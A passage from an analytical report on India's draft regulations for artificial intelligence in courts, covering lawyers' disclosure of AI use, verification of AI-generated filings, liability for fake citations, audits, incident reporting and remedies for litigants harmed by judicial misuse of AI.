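The copy of the draft on the Calcutta High Court's website ends at regulation 57, with no annexures, and its table of contents lists none. The Allahabad High Court's website has a later copy, which the Supreme Court of India issued with its notice extending the consultation. That copy has no annexures either.

The forms would determine how much lawyers have to disclose. Annexure I could be a single box to tick, or it could require a lawyer to list every tool, prompt and correction. People who commented on the draft could not tell which. Mishra and colleagues ask the committee to publish the annexures and allow another round of comments on them. That would take a few weeks, less time than the committee has already spent on the draft since the consultation closed. If a High Court brought regulation 43 into force without the forms, lawyers would have to make a declaration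 with no set format for it.

### Verification before filing

Regulation 3(1)(y) defines generative AI as systems that generate new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns in existing data. The definition also bars anyone from filing or producing such content in any court without disclosing its origin and having it verified through "a designated centralised mechanism". This would be one of the most demanding rules in the draft, but a lawyer who turned straight to the regulation on disclosure would miss it. Mishra and colleagues want the committee to move it into the main chapters.

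Regulation 43 requires a lawyer to declare AI help of any kind, but central verification applies only to content that AI generated. The draft does not specify how much a person must rewrite an AI paragraph before it no longer counts as AI-generated.

Regulation 44 would create the AI Content Verification Authority, which is probably meant to do the verifying. It would be in charge of the "oversight, operation, and continuous updation" of standards, tools and protocols for generated content. The word "operation" suggests that its staff might check each filing, but it could also mean that the body would only maintain the standards and software while lawyers ran the checks themselves. The draft does not settle this, and it sets no membership, fee or time limit for a check. Each Appropriate Authority would set up its own body, so there could be at least 26 of them rather than one central body.

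The choice between the two readings makes an enormous practical difference. The totals that the government gives Parliament count pending cases rather than documents filed, but they allow a rough estimate. About 56.3 million cases were pending in July 2026. Assume that some share of them, s, produces one AI-generated document a year, that a person needs ten minutes to check each document, and that a full-time officer can spend 1,500 hours a year on checking. Then:

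officers needed = 56.3 million × s × (1/6 hour) / 1,500 hours

| Share of cases with one AI-generated document a year | Documents | Hours of checking | Full-time officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 563,000 | 94,000 | 63 |
| 10% | 5.6 million | 938,000 | 625 |
| 50% | 28 million | 4.7 million | 3,100 |

The true share is unknown, but 1% looks far too low. In a 2024 UNESCO survey cited by the Alternative Law Forum, a civil society group, 44% of the judges who responded used ChatGPT or similar tools for work, and lawyers have at least as much reason to do so. Ten minutes is also optimistic, because it might be enough to confirm that five rulings exist but not to read them. On the other hand, many old cases go years without a new document.

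Software could do the first check in seconds and send only the doubtful documents to a person. But Liu and colleagues found that even a capable model, GPT-5, raises many false alarms, and a false alarm here would delay someone's case. The draft makes no exception for urgent bail applications or suits filed on the last day the law allows, where a delay would matter most.

A central body could confirm that a ruling exists and contains the quoted words, but only a trial can establish facts such as whether a tenant paid the rent in March. A "verified" stamp might make a judge less careful with the whole document. If the body missed a fake precedent, the order would still be void under the July ruling on fake precedents.

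The second reading of regulation 44 is therefore the only realistic one. The body could offer a free citation checker based on the courts' own records, publish its error rates, and leave responsibility for each filing with the person who signs it. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*, which examines the case for mandatory checks before filing, reports that over 85% of litigation is finally decided in the district courts. A checker that covered only Supreme Court rulings would be of limited use in those courts.

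### From grammar checkers to enhanced recordings

The draft excludes general-purpose software from its definition of AI unless the software has AI embedded in it. Most current word processors do, so a lawyer who used one to correct a comma would have to disclose it. Mishra and colleagues consider this distinction unworkable because nearly all digital tools now include some AI, and they recommend deleting the exclusion. Deleting it would make the disclosure problem worse, since almost every typed document would need a certificate. A better rule would exempt the use of AI for spelling, grammar and formatting but cover its use to rewrite a whole paragraph of argument.

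A lawyer uses an AI search engine to find a real ruling on late rent, reads it and quotes it from the official report. Regulation 43 requires a declaration because the lawyer used an AI tool to prepare the pleading, but the central verification rule should not apply because the pleading contains no generated text. The judge would learn little from the declaration, because this lawyer has already removed the risk by reading the ruling, and a lawyer who copied the tool's summary without opening the ruling would file an identical form.

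If a farm worker who speaks only Odia swears an affidavit about unpaid wages and a lawyer uses AI to translate it into English, the translation is generated content and needs both a declaration and central verification. When a court translates a document with the same software, regulation 19 requires only that a person check the translation against the original. Parties should have the same option. Filing the Odia affidavit with a bilingual person's signed comparison of the two texts would protect the worker better than a check by a central office that may have no Odia speaker.

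A litigant who cannot afford a lawyer may ask a free chatbot to write a complaint, without knowing that the declaration exists or being able to tell a real ruling from a fake one. Regulation 19 also permits courts to run chatbots and AI filing assistance for the public. On a literal reading, a litigant who prepared a form with the court's own tool would have to declare to the court that AI had helped. Registry staff could ask one plain question in the local language, check any citations, and accept the filing even if the certificate is missing, because the litigant could lose the case if they rejected it.

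A landlord might use AI to remove traffic noise from a recorded phone call before offering it as evidence. A simple filter weakens certain frequencies, while a generative tool predicts what the speech probably sounded like and may produce a clear word where the original contains only noise. Regulation 43 would require a declaration for the generative tool, and also for the filter if it used AI.

Regulation 20(1)(h) also prohibits submitting AI output as "an independent source of evidence" without full disclosure that AI generated it. If the landlord filed the original as well, the cleaned version might count as a listening aid rather than an independent source. The rule on synthetic data probably would not apply, because it covers only data not "directly collected from real-world events or persons", and the recording is of a real call. That rule would apply to a cloned voice saying things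 the tenant never said.

Disclosing the use of AI would not make evidence reliable. A party could submit a properly labelled chatbot opinion and the judge could still give it no weight, as the Delhi High Court did in the Louboutin case. Indian evidence law already requires a certificate for electronic records, but a certificate that an audio file is unchanged does not show how software altered the recording before it was saved. For enhanced recordings, courts should require the original and enhanced versions and the name of the software.

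These rules would also do little against deliberate forgery. The Tribune's *Supreme Court asks BCI to form expert panel* (2026) reports that two Supreme Court judges complained in January 2026 that couples in matrimonial disputes were creating evidence, increasingly with AI. A husband who forges his wife's voice will not declare it in Annexure I. The requirement to declare would give the court another ground for punishing him, but only after someone had exposed the forgery by other means.

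### Liability for false material

Under regulation 43(6), anyone who submits material that is fabricated, false, misleading or inaccurate "by reason of its AI-generated character" bears full responsibility for it. Blaming the AI is no defence, and the court may make whatever orders it thinks fit.

Regulation 43(6) is stricter than the July judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), which treats citing AI-generated precedents "without verification" as misconduct by an advocate. The regulation does not mention verification, so a lawyer who checked carefully and missed one subtle error would also be responsible. It is also stricter than the draft's rules for court officers, who, unlike lawyers, can waive verification and might still be able to blame a hallucination for a subtle mistake.

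"The person submitting" could also be the wrong person to blame. An advocate might file a doctored recording that a client had presented as genuine. The Odia-speaking worker might be held to an English sentence that AI got wrong. A court could consider this when choosing its order, but the draft gives no guidance on intent, carelessness or ability to pay. In its response to the draft, the Alternative Law Forum objects to undefined consequences and excessive discretion.

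If a lawyer denies using AI, the words "by reason of" require the court to decide whether a false citation came from a chatbot or a clerk's mistake before it can apply regulation 43(6). Making the signer responsible for every false citation, whatever its origin, would avoid that inquiry.

Indian courts already penalise filings that show signs of AI use, even without a disclosure rule. In January 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered a litigant to pay Rs 50,000 in costs over written submissions with "give-away features" of AI, according to NUSRL Ranchi's *From ChatGPT Citations to Constitutional Courts*. Style alone is weak evidence because a person can write like a chatbot, but false quotations are much stronger. NUSRL Ranchi also describes a Delhi High Court case in which a petition cited paragraphs 73 and 74 of a judgment that had only 27. The other side pointed this out, and the petitioner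 withdrew in September 2025.

### The Bar Council of India

Courts can reject a filing or order costs, but disciplining advocates is the job of the Bar Council of India and the state bar councils. The Bar Council of India set out its position in a reply to Parliament, which Choudhury reported in *Can lawyers face action for AI-generated fake citations?* on 4 June, the day after the draft came out. The Council says lawyers may use AI for preliminary research, drafting help, summaries, transcription and similar work. They must verify every statute, precedent, quotation and legal proposition against an authoritative source, and must not upload privileged or confidential material to insecure platforms.

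On responsibility, the Council argues that "the machine neither signs the pleading nor owes duties to the court." It told Parliament that sections 35 and 36 of the Advocates Act, 1961 already allow disciplinary proceedings over false citations, and that it could issue guidance whenever necessary. Penalties under the Act range from a reprimand to removal from the roll of advocates. The reply did not propose a duty to disclose AI use.

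The Supreme Court wanted more than this. On 5 May, in *Gummadi Usha Rani*, it had asked the Council for an expert panel that would report back to the Court, The Tribune reported. The July judgment directed the Council to form a committee on advocates who submit fake precedents, prescribe a guiding principle to prevent this, and set out the disciplinary action that will follow a breach. It set no deadline. The judges also closed the appeal, so they cannot ask about progress at a later hearing in that case, though they could still do so in *Gummadi Usha Rani*.

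Five days later, the same two judges decided *Ajay Vijh v. Indian Banks Association*, a dispute about an advocate whom the banking industry had put on a caution list for alleged negligence. The Supreme Court of India (2026) held that the bar councils have exclusive jurisdiction over advocates' professional conduct. It also ordered an audit of the Bar Council of India's disciplinary mechanism, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Autonomy and Self-regulation for Lawyers* (2026). A court applying regulation 43(6) would therefore have to leave suspension or disbarment to a body whose own procedures were under examination.

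The Council responded quickly to *Ajay Vijh*. On 8 July, it announced several measures to implement the judgment, including new committees and a National Legal Academy, SCC Online reported in *BCI to Constitute Committees, Establish National Legal Academy Following SC Directions* (2026). It is unclear whether the Council has formed the committee on fake precedents or written the norms. On 21 November, Supreme Court judge Prasanna B. Varale was still cautioning lawyers against relying blindly on AI when drafting court filings, according to Joshi's *Never rely blindly on chatbots or submit misleading AI-generated filings*.

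### Whether a declaration would help

A declaration could help a busy judge identify which filings need a closer look. It could also make a lawyer pause before signing. A false declaration would be easier to punish than a careless citation, but all these benefits depend on who complies.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 filings, 500 are prepared with AI. Of these, 25 contain a fake citation, and the other 500 filings contain none. If everyone complied, the judge would find all 25 fakes among the declared filings. But careless lawyers are probably less likely to fill in the form. If people declared 80% of the clean AI-assisted filings but only 40% of those with fakes, the court would receive 390 declarations. Ten of the declared filings (2.6%) would contain a fake, compared with 15 of the 610 undeclared ones (2.5%). The declaration would be useless as a warning, and a judge who checked only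 the declared filings would miss most of the fakes.

Declaring AI use could also harm honest users. Choudhury reports that the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association considers routine disclosure impractical and argues that it could prejudice litigants or influence the judge. In February, a Supreme Court bench led by Chief Justice Kant said that using AI to draft petitions was "absolutely uncalled for", after finding a petition that cited a non-existent case called "Mercy versus Mankind". That remark might make lawyers hesitate to declare AI use even when a petition is accurate.

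Disclosure could also expose material covered by privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A prompt such as "find a way around the email my client sent in June" would reveal a weakness in the case. Regulation 43(4) lets courts ask about the "nature and extent" of AI assistance. It does not expressly let them demand prompts, but it has no exception for privileged material. Regulation 54 preserves other laws, so the privilege rules in India's evidence statute should still apply. The draft should nevertheless limit courts' questions to which tool was used, which parts of the document it generated and how those parts were checked.

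### Disclosure rules abroad

Canada's Federal Court requires documents prepared for litigation to declare any AI-generated content in their first paragraph, under a notice it issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024. The duty does not apply if AI only suggested changes to a person's own text and the person considered them and made them by hand. This would exempt most uses of a grammar checker or search engine. Some lawyers have ignored the rule. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), a lawyer relied on a legal AI tool and cited non-existent rulings without making the declaration.

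In November 2023, the United States Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the generated text for accuracy. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings and that using AI would not excuse a breach.

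In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council considered a similar choice in *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation that ran from February to April. The Council offered a specific declaration of AI use by legal representatives as an alternative to its main proposal. It also saw no pressing case for requiring lawyers to state how far they had used AI in preparing disclosure lists, which identify the documents that one side must reveal to the other.

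The Indian draft goes further than Canada's rule by covering AI help of any kind and adding central verification. The Advocates-on-Record Association's alternative is closer to the Fifth Circuit's reminder, but requires a signature. It would amend the certificate that advocates already sign when they ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal. They would certify that they had personally verified every citation, precedent and statutory authority. This would apply equally to a chatbot's fabrication and a clerk's mistake, without requiring lawyers to disclose prompts or the court to define AI. The certificate could become a routine form too, unless lawyers also had to attach the quoted page of each ruling.

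That certificate would not cover facts or evidence, so courts would still need a declaration for AI-generated translations, images and recordings. Extending the certificate to district courts would matter more than perfecting it in the Supreme Court, because most cases end in the district courts. Judges should sign an equivalent certificate for authorities they find themselves, since, according to the bank, no lawyer had cited the six rulings in the guarantee dispute.

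## Legal force, audits, breaches and remedies

The draft rules use binding language but cite no law that would make them binding. High Courts could adopt most of them under existing powers if they followed the proper procedure. Even then, a litigant harmed by a court's misuse of AI would depend mainly on an ordinary appeal, because the draft lists no penalties and does not specify what happens to the affected judgment.

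### Where the power could come from

Court rules in India usually begin by naming the constitutional article or statute that authorises them. The Supreme Court of India's draft names none, and the accompanying notice mentions only that the draft was prepared "under the aegis of" the AI Committee. Dave (2026), in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts*, objects that this committee has no power to make law. The Court set up the committee in 2019 to build tools such as its translation software.

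The Constitution gives the Supreme Court and the High Courts separate powers to make rules:

- Article 145 lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval and subject to any law that Parliament passes.
- Article 225 preserves the rule-making powers that the older High Courts had before the Constitution took effect in 1950, subject to later legislation. Newer High Courts have similar powers under the statutes that created them.
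- Article 227 gives each High Court superintendence over the courts and tribunals in its territory. It can make general rules for the lower courts' proceedings, but the state's Governor must approve them first.

None of these articles lets the Supreme Court write procedural rules for a High Court. The Supreme Court has authority over a High Court through its judgments, but no general power to tell it how to run its registry or buy software. Dave points out that each High Court supervises the courts beneath it, but no provision makes a High Court answerable to the Supreme Court on administrative matters. The draft, however, would require all courts to comply with the Apex Body's "minimum mandatory standards" and would let a High Court add only directions consistent with them.

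The rules would start in a High Court only when its Chief Justice notified them. A defender of the draft could reasonably call this voluntary adoption, but the Constitution gives the rule-making power to the High Court, not to its Chief Justice alone, and the draft does not mention the Governor's approval. The Apex Body could also raise its standards later without the High Court's consent.

Some of the draft needs no rule-making power, because a court can already tell its own staff to test software, keep a register and check translations. Dave's main example of overreach is regulation 46(9), which limits suppliers' exclusive rights, because only statutes can allocate intellectual property. But a court could get the same result by writing the limit into its contracts, and the limit would then fail only against a company that had never signed one.

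The duties on lawyers and litigants are harder to justify as internal management. Dave accepts that a court can ask for a declaration of AI use, but argues that each court must do so under its own powers. The Advocates Act recognises the Supreme Court's authority over advocates who appear before it and gives each High Court a separate power over its own forum. If a registry refused a petition because it had no AI certificate, the litigant could challenge the rule, and the final appeal would go to the Supreme Court, whose committee wrote the rule.

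The Supreme Court could instead impose some duties through a judgment. In *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan* (1997), it issued guidelines on sexual harassment at work that were binding until Parliament legislated. The bench hearing the pending case *Gummadi Usha Rani* could do something similar for AI. But Dave cites *P. Ramachandra Rao v. State of Karnataka* (2002), in which seven judges rejected the Court's earlier time limits for trials as judicial legislation. A judgment could safely require judges to verify citations, but it would be a poor way to create an Apex Body with five committees and a budget.

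Dave would prefer a model framework that each High Court could adopt or reject. The Supreme Court already works this way in other areas. Its list of committees includes one for "Model Case Flow Management Rules" in High Courts and trial courts, and a separate one for the Supreme Court's own rules. Dave also describes California's stricter version. The Judicial Council, the state's rule-making body for court administration, requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt a policy, but each court writes its own.

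Under model rules, a reluctant High Court could do nothing. The present draft has the same weakness, since it does not require any Chief Justice to bring the rules into force. Model rules that a High Court had properly adopted would be much easier to defend if a litigant challenged them.

### Tribunals and national benches

The statute that creates a tribunal usually determines who writes its procedure. Under the Companies Act, 2013, for example, the central government makes rules for the company law tribunal, and the tribunal can regulate its own procedure subject to those rules. Article 227 extends a High Court's superintendence to tribunals, but its clause on making general rules refers only to courts. A High Court Chief Justice's notification would therefore be a weak legal basis for changing how a tribunal conducts its cases. The government could avoid this problem by adopting the rules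 under each tribunal's own statute.

The draft also divides control over national tribunals awkwardly. Each High Court's Chief Justice would bring the rules into force for tribunals within that court's jurisdiction, but the Supreme Court's AI Committee would supervise tribunals that operate nationally. The company law tribunal has benches in several cities, so the rules could take effect at its Mumbai bench a year before its Delhi bench, even though the same committee would supervise both.

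Because of that gap, the rules could apply to only one stage of a case. The guarantee dispute began before the tribunal's Mumbai bench and went on appeal to a tribunal in New Delhi. If only the Bombay High Court had brought the rules into force, the Mumbai bench would have had to declare its use of AI, but the appellate tribunal would not have. The drafters could solve this by letting the Chief Justice of India set one start date for every bench of a national tribunal, provided the government gave the rules a proper legal basis in tribunals.

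### Starting dates, waivers and other laws

A Chief Justice could bring the list of permitted uses into force in January and the provisions on audits and complaints later. National Law University, Jodhpur, warns of "multi-speed justice", with litigants in one state using AI translation while those in another wait for manual translation. In its submission, the university proposes giving every High Court at most 24 months from the Supreme Court's own notification to bring the rules into force.

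A deadline would stop indefinite delay, but it would also weaken the argument that High Courts adopt the rules voluntarily. Linking the provisions would protect litigants without imposing a deadline, because a High Court could not approve new tools under the rules until it had also started audits, incident reporting and complaint handling.

Under regulation 54, other laws prevail if they conflict with the draft. The "absolute" prohibitions in regulation 20 would therefore bind Chief Justices but not legislatures. A valid Act of Parliament requiring risk scores in bail hearings, for example, would override the ban.

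Jodhpur's submission warns that the phrase "any other law on the subject" could include a ministry's circulars, which would let the executive interfere with the courts. Regulation 54(4) partly prevents this by making the draft rules prevail over administrative instructions that give people less protection. The submission proposes a clearer order of priority: the Constitution, statutes, the regulations and then executive instructions.

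The same clause would probably leave in force the Kerala High Court's stricter ban on using AI for findings or judgments. The draft overrides administrative instructions only where it protects people better, and Kerala's ban is more protective than the draft. Regulation 16 would still require the High Court to record reasons for the restriction.

Regulation 56 lets a Chief Justice relax or modify any rule except those in regulation 20 for a specific court, AI system or set of circumstances. The Chief Justice must put the reasons in writing, and the change may not violate the general principles in Chapter II. The Chief Justice must tell the Apex Body within two weeks, but need not tell the public.

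Jodhpur's submission warns that a Chief Justice could use this power to relax audits, human review or impact assessments across an entire High Court's territory. The general principles would prevent the worst of this, because they include periodic audits and human review of high-risk uses. But they do not set the length of the audit cycle, so a Chief Justice could probably stretch it from one year to three. They also do not protect the yearly public report. The submission would require the Chief Justice to consult the Apex Body before using the power on high-risk tools or on anything that affects liberty or fundamental rights. Publishing each waiver on the court's website would be simpler, and it would let the people affected challenge it.

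### Audits behind closed doors

Courts would have to audit every AI tool's technical performance, legal compliance and ethics at least once a year. Regulation 38 requires them to conduct these audits "in-house" and forbids them to share source code, algorithms, datasets or other architectural information with a third party for an audit outside court premises.

This wording leaves some doubt about whether outside auditors may work at the court. The second rule seems to allow it, since it restricts only audits done elsewhere, but "in-house" suggests that the court's own staff must do the audit. A cautious official would probably not let outside auditors in.

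Courts have good reasons for secrecy. Someone with a filing system's source code could search it for ways to break in. A dataset of case files might contain the names of rape complainants or the addresses of protected witnesses. Suppliers also have trade secrets and might refuse to work with a court that gave their code to a competitor.

But secrecy also means that the courts judge their own tools. IndiaLaw's *India’s Supreme Court Proposes Comprehensive Framework to Govern Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, a law firm's analysis, questions whether in-house auditors would have enough skill and independence. The AI Secretariat has a particular conflict of interest, because an unfavourable audit of an administrative tool could suggest that it was wrong to approve the tool. IndiaLaw also suggests that suppliers may have to support the audits directly. An auditor who relies on the supplier's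 engineers to explain a system may miss problems that the engineers don't mention.

Jodhpur's submission proposes a panel of vetted outside firms, like that of the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the government's accounts. It answers most of the security objection by distinguishing between inspecting source code, which courts could continue to restrict, and testing how a tool behaves, which outsiders could do.

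An outside team could audit a translation tool by writing 500 passages of invented testimony and preparing correct translations. Court staff would run the passages through the tool on the court's own machines and return only the output. The team could then count the serious errors in each language without seeing any code or real case files. To stop the supplier from tuning the tool to the test, the team would keep the passages secret until the test and write new ones each year.

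A tool might pass this kind of audit and still have a security hole, or handle invented testimony better than a frightened witness's real words. So in-house staff would still need to inspect the system and compare a sample of its real output with the originals. The outside audit would give the public a result from someone who had no part in approving the tool.

The draft is also vague about what follows a bad audit. Under regulation 9, the findings determine whether a tool stays in use, but regulation 38 only requires that they be sent to the Appropriate Authority and the AI Register. Neither sets a pass mark or a deadline for fixing a fault. A committee could record that a transcription tool had failed in Marathi and leave the tool in use while discussing what to do.

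### Incidents, breakdowns and yearly reports

Each AI Secretariat would keep a database of AI incidents, with their causes, consequences and remedies. Incidents include substantial risks of harm as well as actual harm, so an AI mistranslation of a bail condition could count even if a clerk caught it before the order went out. Recording such near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt.

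Most reports would have to come from the officer who supervises the tool. Regulation 39 requires that officer to immediately report any error, malfunction or bias with potential legal consequences. If the officer also made the AI-assisted decision, and is therefore solely accountable for it, an honest report could amount to an admission of fault. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar promise for court staff would probably fill the database faster than a stricter duty to report.

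Advocates and litigants would be the first to notice many errors, but regulation 39 gives them no way to report them. Jodhpur's submission proposes an online complaint portal with fixed deadlines and published statistics. It also proposes sorting incidents into three levels, so that a biased bail order would not wait behind a formatting error in a routine notice.

Every High Court would also need a fall-back plan for AI breakdowns. When a tool fails or the authorities suspend it, the AI Secretariat must activate the plan and, within 24 hours, notify the AI Committee. The draft sets no deadline for resuming the work. The plan depends on keeping people who can do the job by hand. Kerala's courts, for example, now transcribe testimony with AI. If the state let its stenographers go as a result, a written plan would be of little use when the software failed. Regulation 42 requires periodic tests,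 which could include a full day of hearings without the tool.

Regulation 45 requires every High Court, tribunal and commission to publish a yearly report on its AI systems, audit outcomes and incidents. It does not cover the Supreme Court, which runs many of the best-known tools. The Court's AI Committee would prepare an annual report for the Chief Justice and share it with the Apex Body, but would not have to publish it. The Apex Body's own report on AI in Indian courts might cover the Supreme Court's tools, but the draft does not require the same detail. Adding "the Supreme Court" to regulation 45 would close this gap.

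### A tenant who suspects a chatbot

Suppose a tenant in Pune loses an eviction suit. The judgment says she admitted receiving the landlord's notice, although she had denied receiving it, and rejects an argument about subletting that nobody made. Its reasoning reads like a chatbot's. Every precedent it cites is real, so the Supreme Court's rule voiding decisions that rely on fake precedents does not help her.

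Her first difficulty is proving what the judge did. If the judge used an approved tool and completed the Annexure II declaration, she might find that declaration in the file. A judge who secretly used a public chatbot would be unlikely to declare it. The AI Register might show which tools the court may use, but the draft does not require a record of which tool a judge used in each case.

Software meant to detect AI writing would provide weak evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 judgments contain copied AI reasoning, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 judgments with copied reasoning and 45 without, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The invented admission about the notice is better evidence that something went wrong, though a tired judge could make the same mistake without AI.

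The court's own AI tools could automatically save each prompt and answer in a sealed log that only an appeal court could open, after a party had shown a good reason. This would protect ordinary deliberations while preserving evidence of serious misuse. But the draft might prevent it, because regulation 20 bans the "continuous monitoring of judicial officers" unless a law specifically authorises it. Judges who disliked the log might also turn to private chatbots, which would leave no record at the court.

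If the tenant did find proof, she would have several possible routes.

| Route | Who decides | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report under regulation 21 | The High Court's AI Committee | Suspension of the AI tool or other remedial measures | No stated power to change the eviction order |
| Grievance under regulation 23 | Apex Body | A recommendation | No procedure or deadline |
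| Application under regulation 52 | The court that used the AI | "Appropriate orders" | She must show harm from a prohibited use |
| Ordinary appeal | A higher court | Reversal or a new hearing | Cost and delay |
| Complaint about the judge | The High Court | Discipline | It does not change the eviction order |

Regulation 21 requires a report to the AI Secretariat for every breach of regulation 20, but does not specify who must make it. The AI Committee then holds an enquiry. The tenant has no stated right to take part, to see the result or to get an answer by a set date. The committee's one named remedy, suspending the AI system, makes little sense for a public chatbot that the court never approved. Jodhpur's submission would suspend a court's tool as soon as an enquiry began and make those responsible liable to disciplinary, contractual or legal consequences.

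Only parties harmed by a use that regulation 20 prohibits can apply under regulation 52. The tenant would have a weak claim under the ban on decisions by AI alone, because the judge could easily answer that he had read the pleadings too. She would have a much stronger claim under the ban on undisclosed AI in matters that affect a party's rights. She would need to prove only that the judge used the chatbot and concealed it, and that this harmed her. But the judge might argue that he would have evicted her anyway.

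Jodhpur's submission identifies three faults in this procedure. It covers only breaches of regulation 20, it sends the complaint to the court that used the AI, and it provides no appeal. The limit to regulation 20 would exclude many ordinary failures. If an officer failed to check an AI translation and a party lost as a result, the procedure would not apply, because translation is a permitted use. Two other provisions help slightly. The Apex Body can hear grievances about any use of AI, and regulation 52(2) lets High Courts create procedures for them, but neither provision guarantees a remedy.

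The second fault is worse in a small court, where the judge who used the chatbot might hear the complaint about it. The submission suggests that a designated higher court hear the complaint instead. It would also send appeals from a district court's grievance order to the High Court's AI Committee. This is a poor choice because the committee may have approved the tool in question and does administrative work. An ordinary bench of the High Court would be more independent.

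It is also unclear whether the trial court could undo its own judgment. Indian civil procedure lets a judge change a signed judgment only to correct slips or after a formal review, which is available on narrow grounds. Criminal courts have even less freedom. Because other laws prevail over the draft, "appropriate orders" probably could not go beyond these limits. The remedy is much more useful where a statute allows a case to be reopened. Jodhpur's submission describes how the income tax tribunal in Bengaluru recalled an order in a Rs 669 crore trust dispute in December 2024, after discovering that the order relied on fictitious judgments from ChatGPT.

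An appeal is therefore the tenant's best route, and regulation 53 preserves her right to appeal. The higher court can examine the evidence again and suspend the eviction in the meantime. She can win by pointing to her written denial of the notice, without proving that AI contributed to the mistake. She should not wait for the result of a regulation 52 application before appealing, because the draft does not pause the deadline for an appeal.

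The draft does not specify what an appeal court should do if a litigant proves secret AI use. Jodhpur's submission proposes that any order relying on AI output must show that the judge applied their own mind to the law and facts, and that failure to analyse and verify the facts be treated as a procedural error. This would give the litigant a clear ground of appeal, though a chatbot can also write a paragraph that looks carefully reasoned. The appeal court could follow the Andhra Pradesh High Court's approach and decide the case itself, which would give the litigant a human judge's decision without another full trial.

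### Disciplining the judge

Regulation 5 keeps judges subject to the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, an international code that covers independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence. A judge who secretly copied a chatbot's reasoning would probably breach several of these principles, but the draft does not list this as misconduct or attach a penalty to it.

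The High Court can already discipline district judges, because Article 235 of the Constitution gives it control over the subordinate courts. It can open an inquiry, withhold a promotion or recommend dismissal. Judges of the High Courts and the Supreme Court are much harder to discipline. The Constitution allows their removal only for "proved misbehaviour or incapacity", after a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The judiciary also has an in-house complaints procedure, but it cannot remove a judge.

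These protections matter because trial judges might rule to please their superiors if a High Court could punish them for every wrong decision. A penalty should depend on how the judge used AI, not on who won the case. Training might be appropriate for a judge who carelessly trusted a tool and admitted doing so, but a judge who hid the use of a banned tool, or lied about it in an inquiry, should face formal proceedings. The Andhra Pradesh High Court accepted that the judge in *Gummadi Usha Rani* had acted in good faith, so Indian courts already make some allowance for intent.

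### Responsibility without compensation

Dave also argues that a committee cannot make advocates across the country bear "full responsibility" for false AI-generated material without a statute. Courts can already punish fabricated material through their contempt and perjury powers, so Dave considers that part of the rule largely unnecessary.

The best reply is that much of the rule restates an existing responsibility. A lawyer who signs a petition answers for its contents whether a clerk or a chatbot drafted it, and ruling out AI as an excuse gives the lawyer a reason to check. IndiaLaw similarly sees regulation 8 as reinforcing the need for judges and officials to verify output independently. This argument is convincing when a person can check the output, but less so for an official who must use a tool that a committee chose and has too little time to review what it produces. Regulation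 8 could also let the committee avoid blame for approving a bad tool, because it places accountability "exclusively" on that official.

The tenant might still receive no compensation. Indian statutes protect judges from civil suits over their judicial acts, and regulation 54 leaves those statutes in force. The suppliers' indemnity covers only the court's losses. Contracts must also divide liability for harm to litigants between the court and the supplier, but litigants are not parties to the contract and so usually could not enforce it.

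In the tenant's case there is no supplier contract, because the judge used a public chatbot. Even if the tenant won her appeal, she might recover only part of her legal costs, and the money would come from the landlord, who had done nothing wrong. A fairer rule would make the court system pay the reasonable costs of any appeal or rehearing that its misuse of AI had made necessary. When an approved tool was at fault, the court could then recover the money from the supplier under the indemnity.
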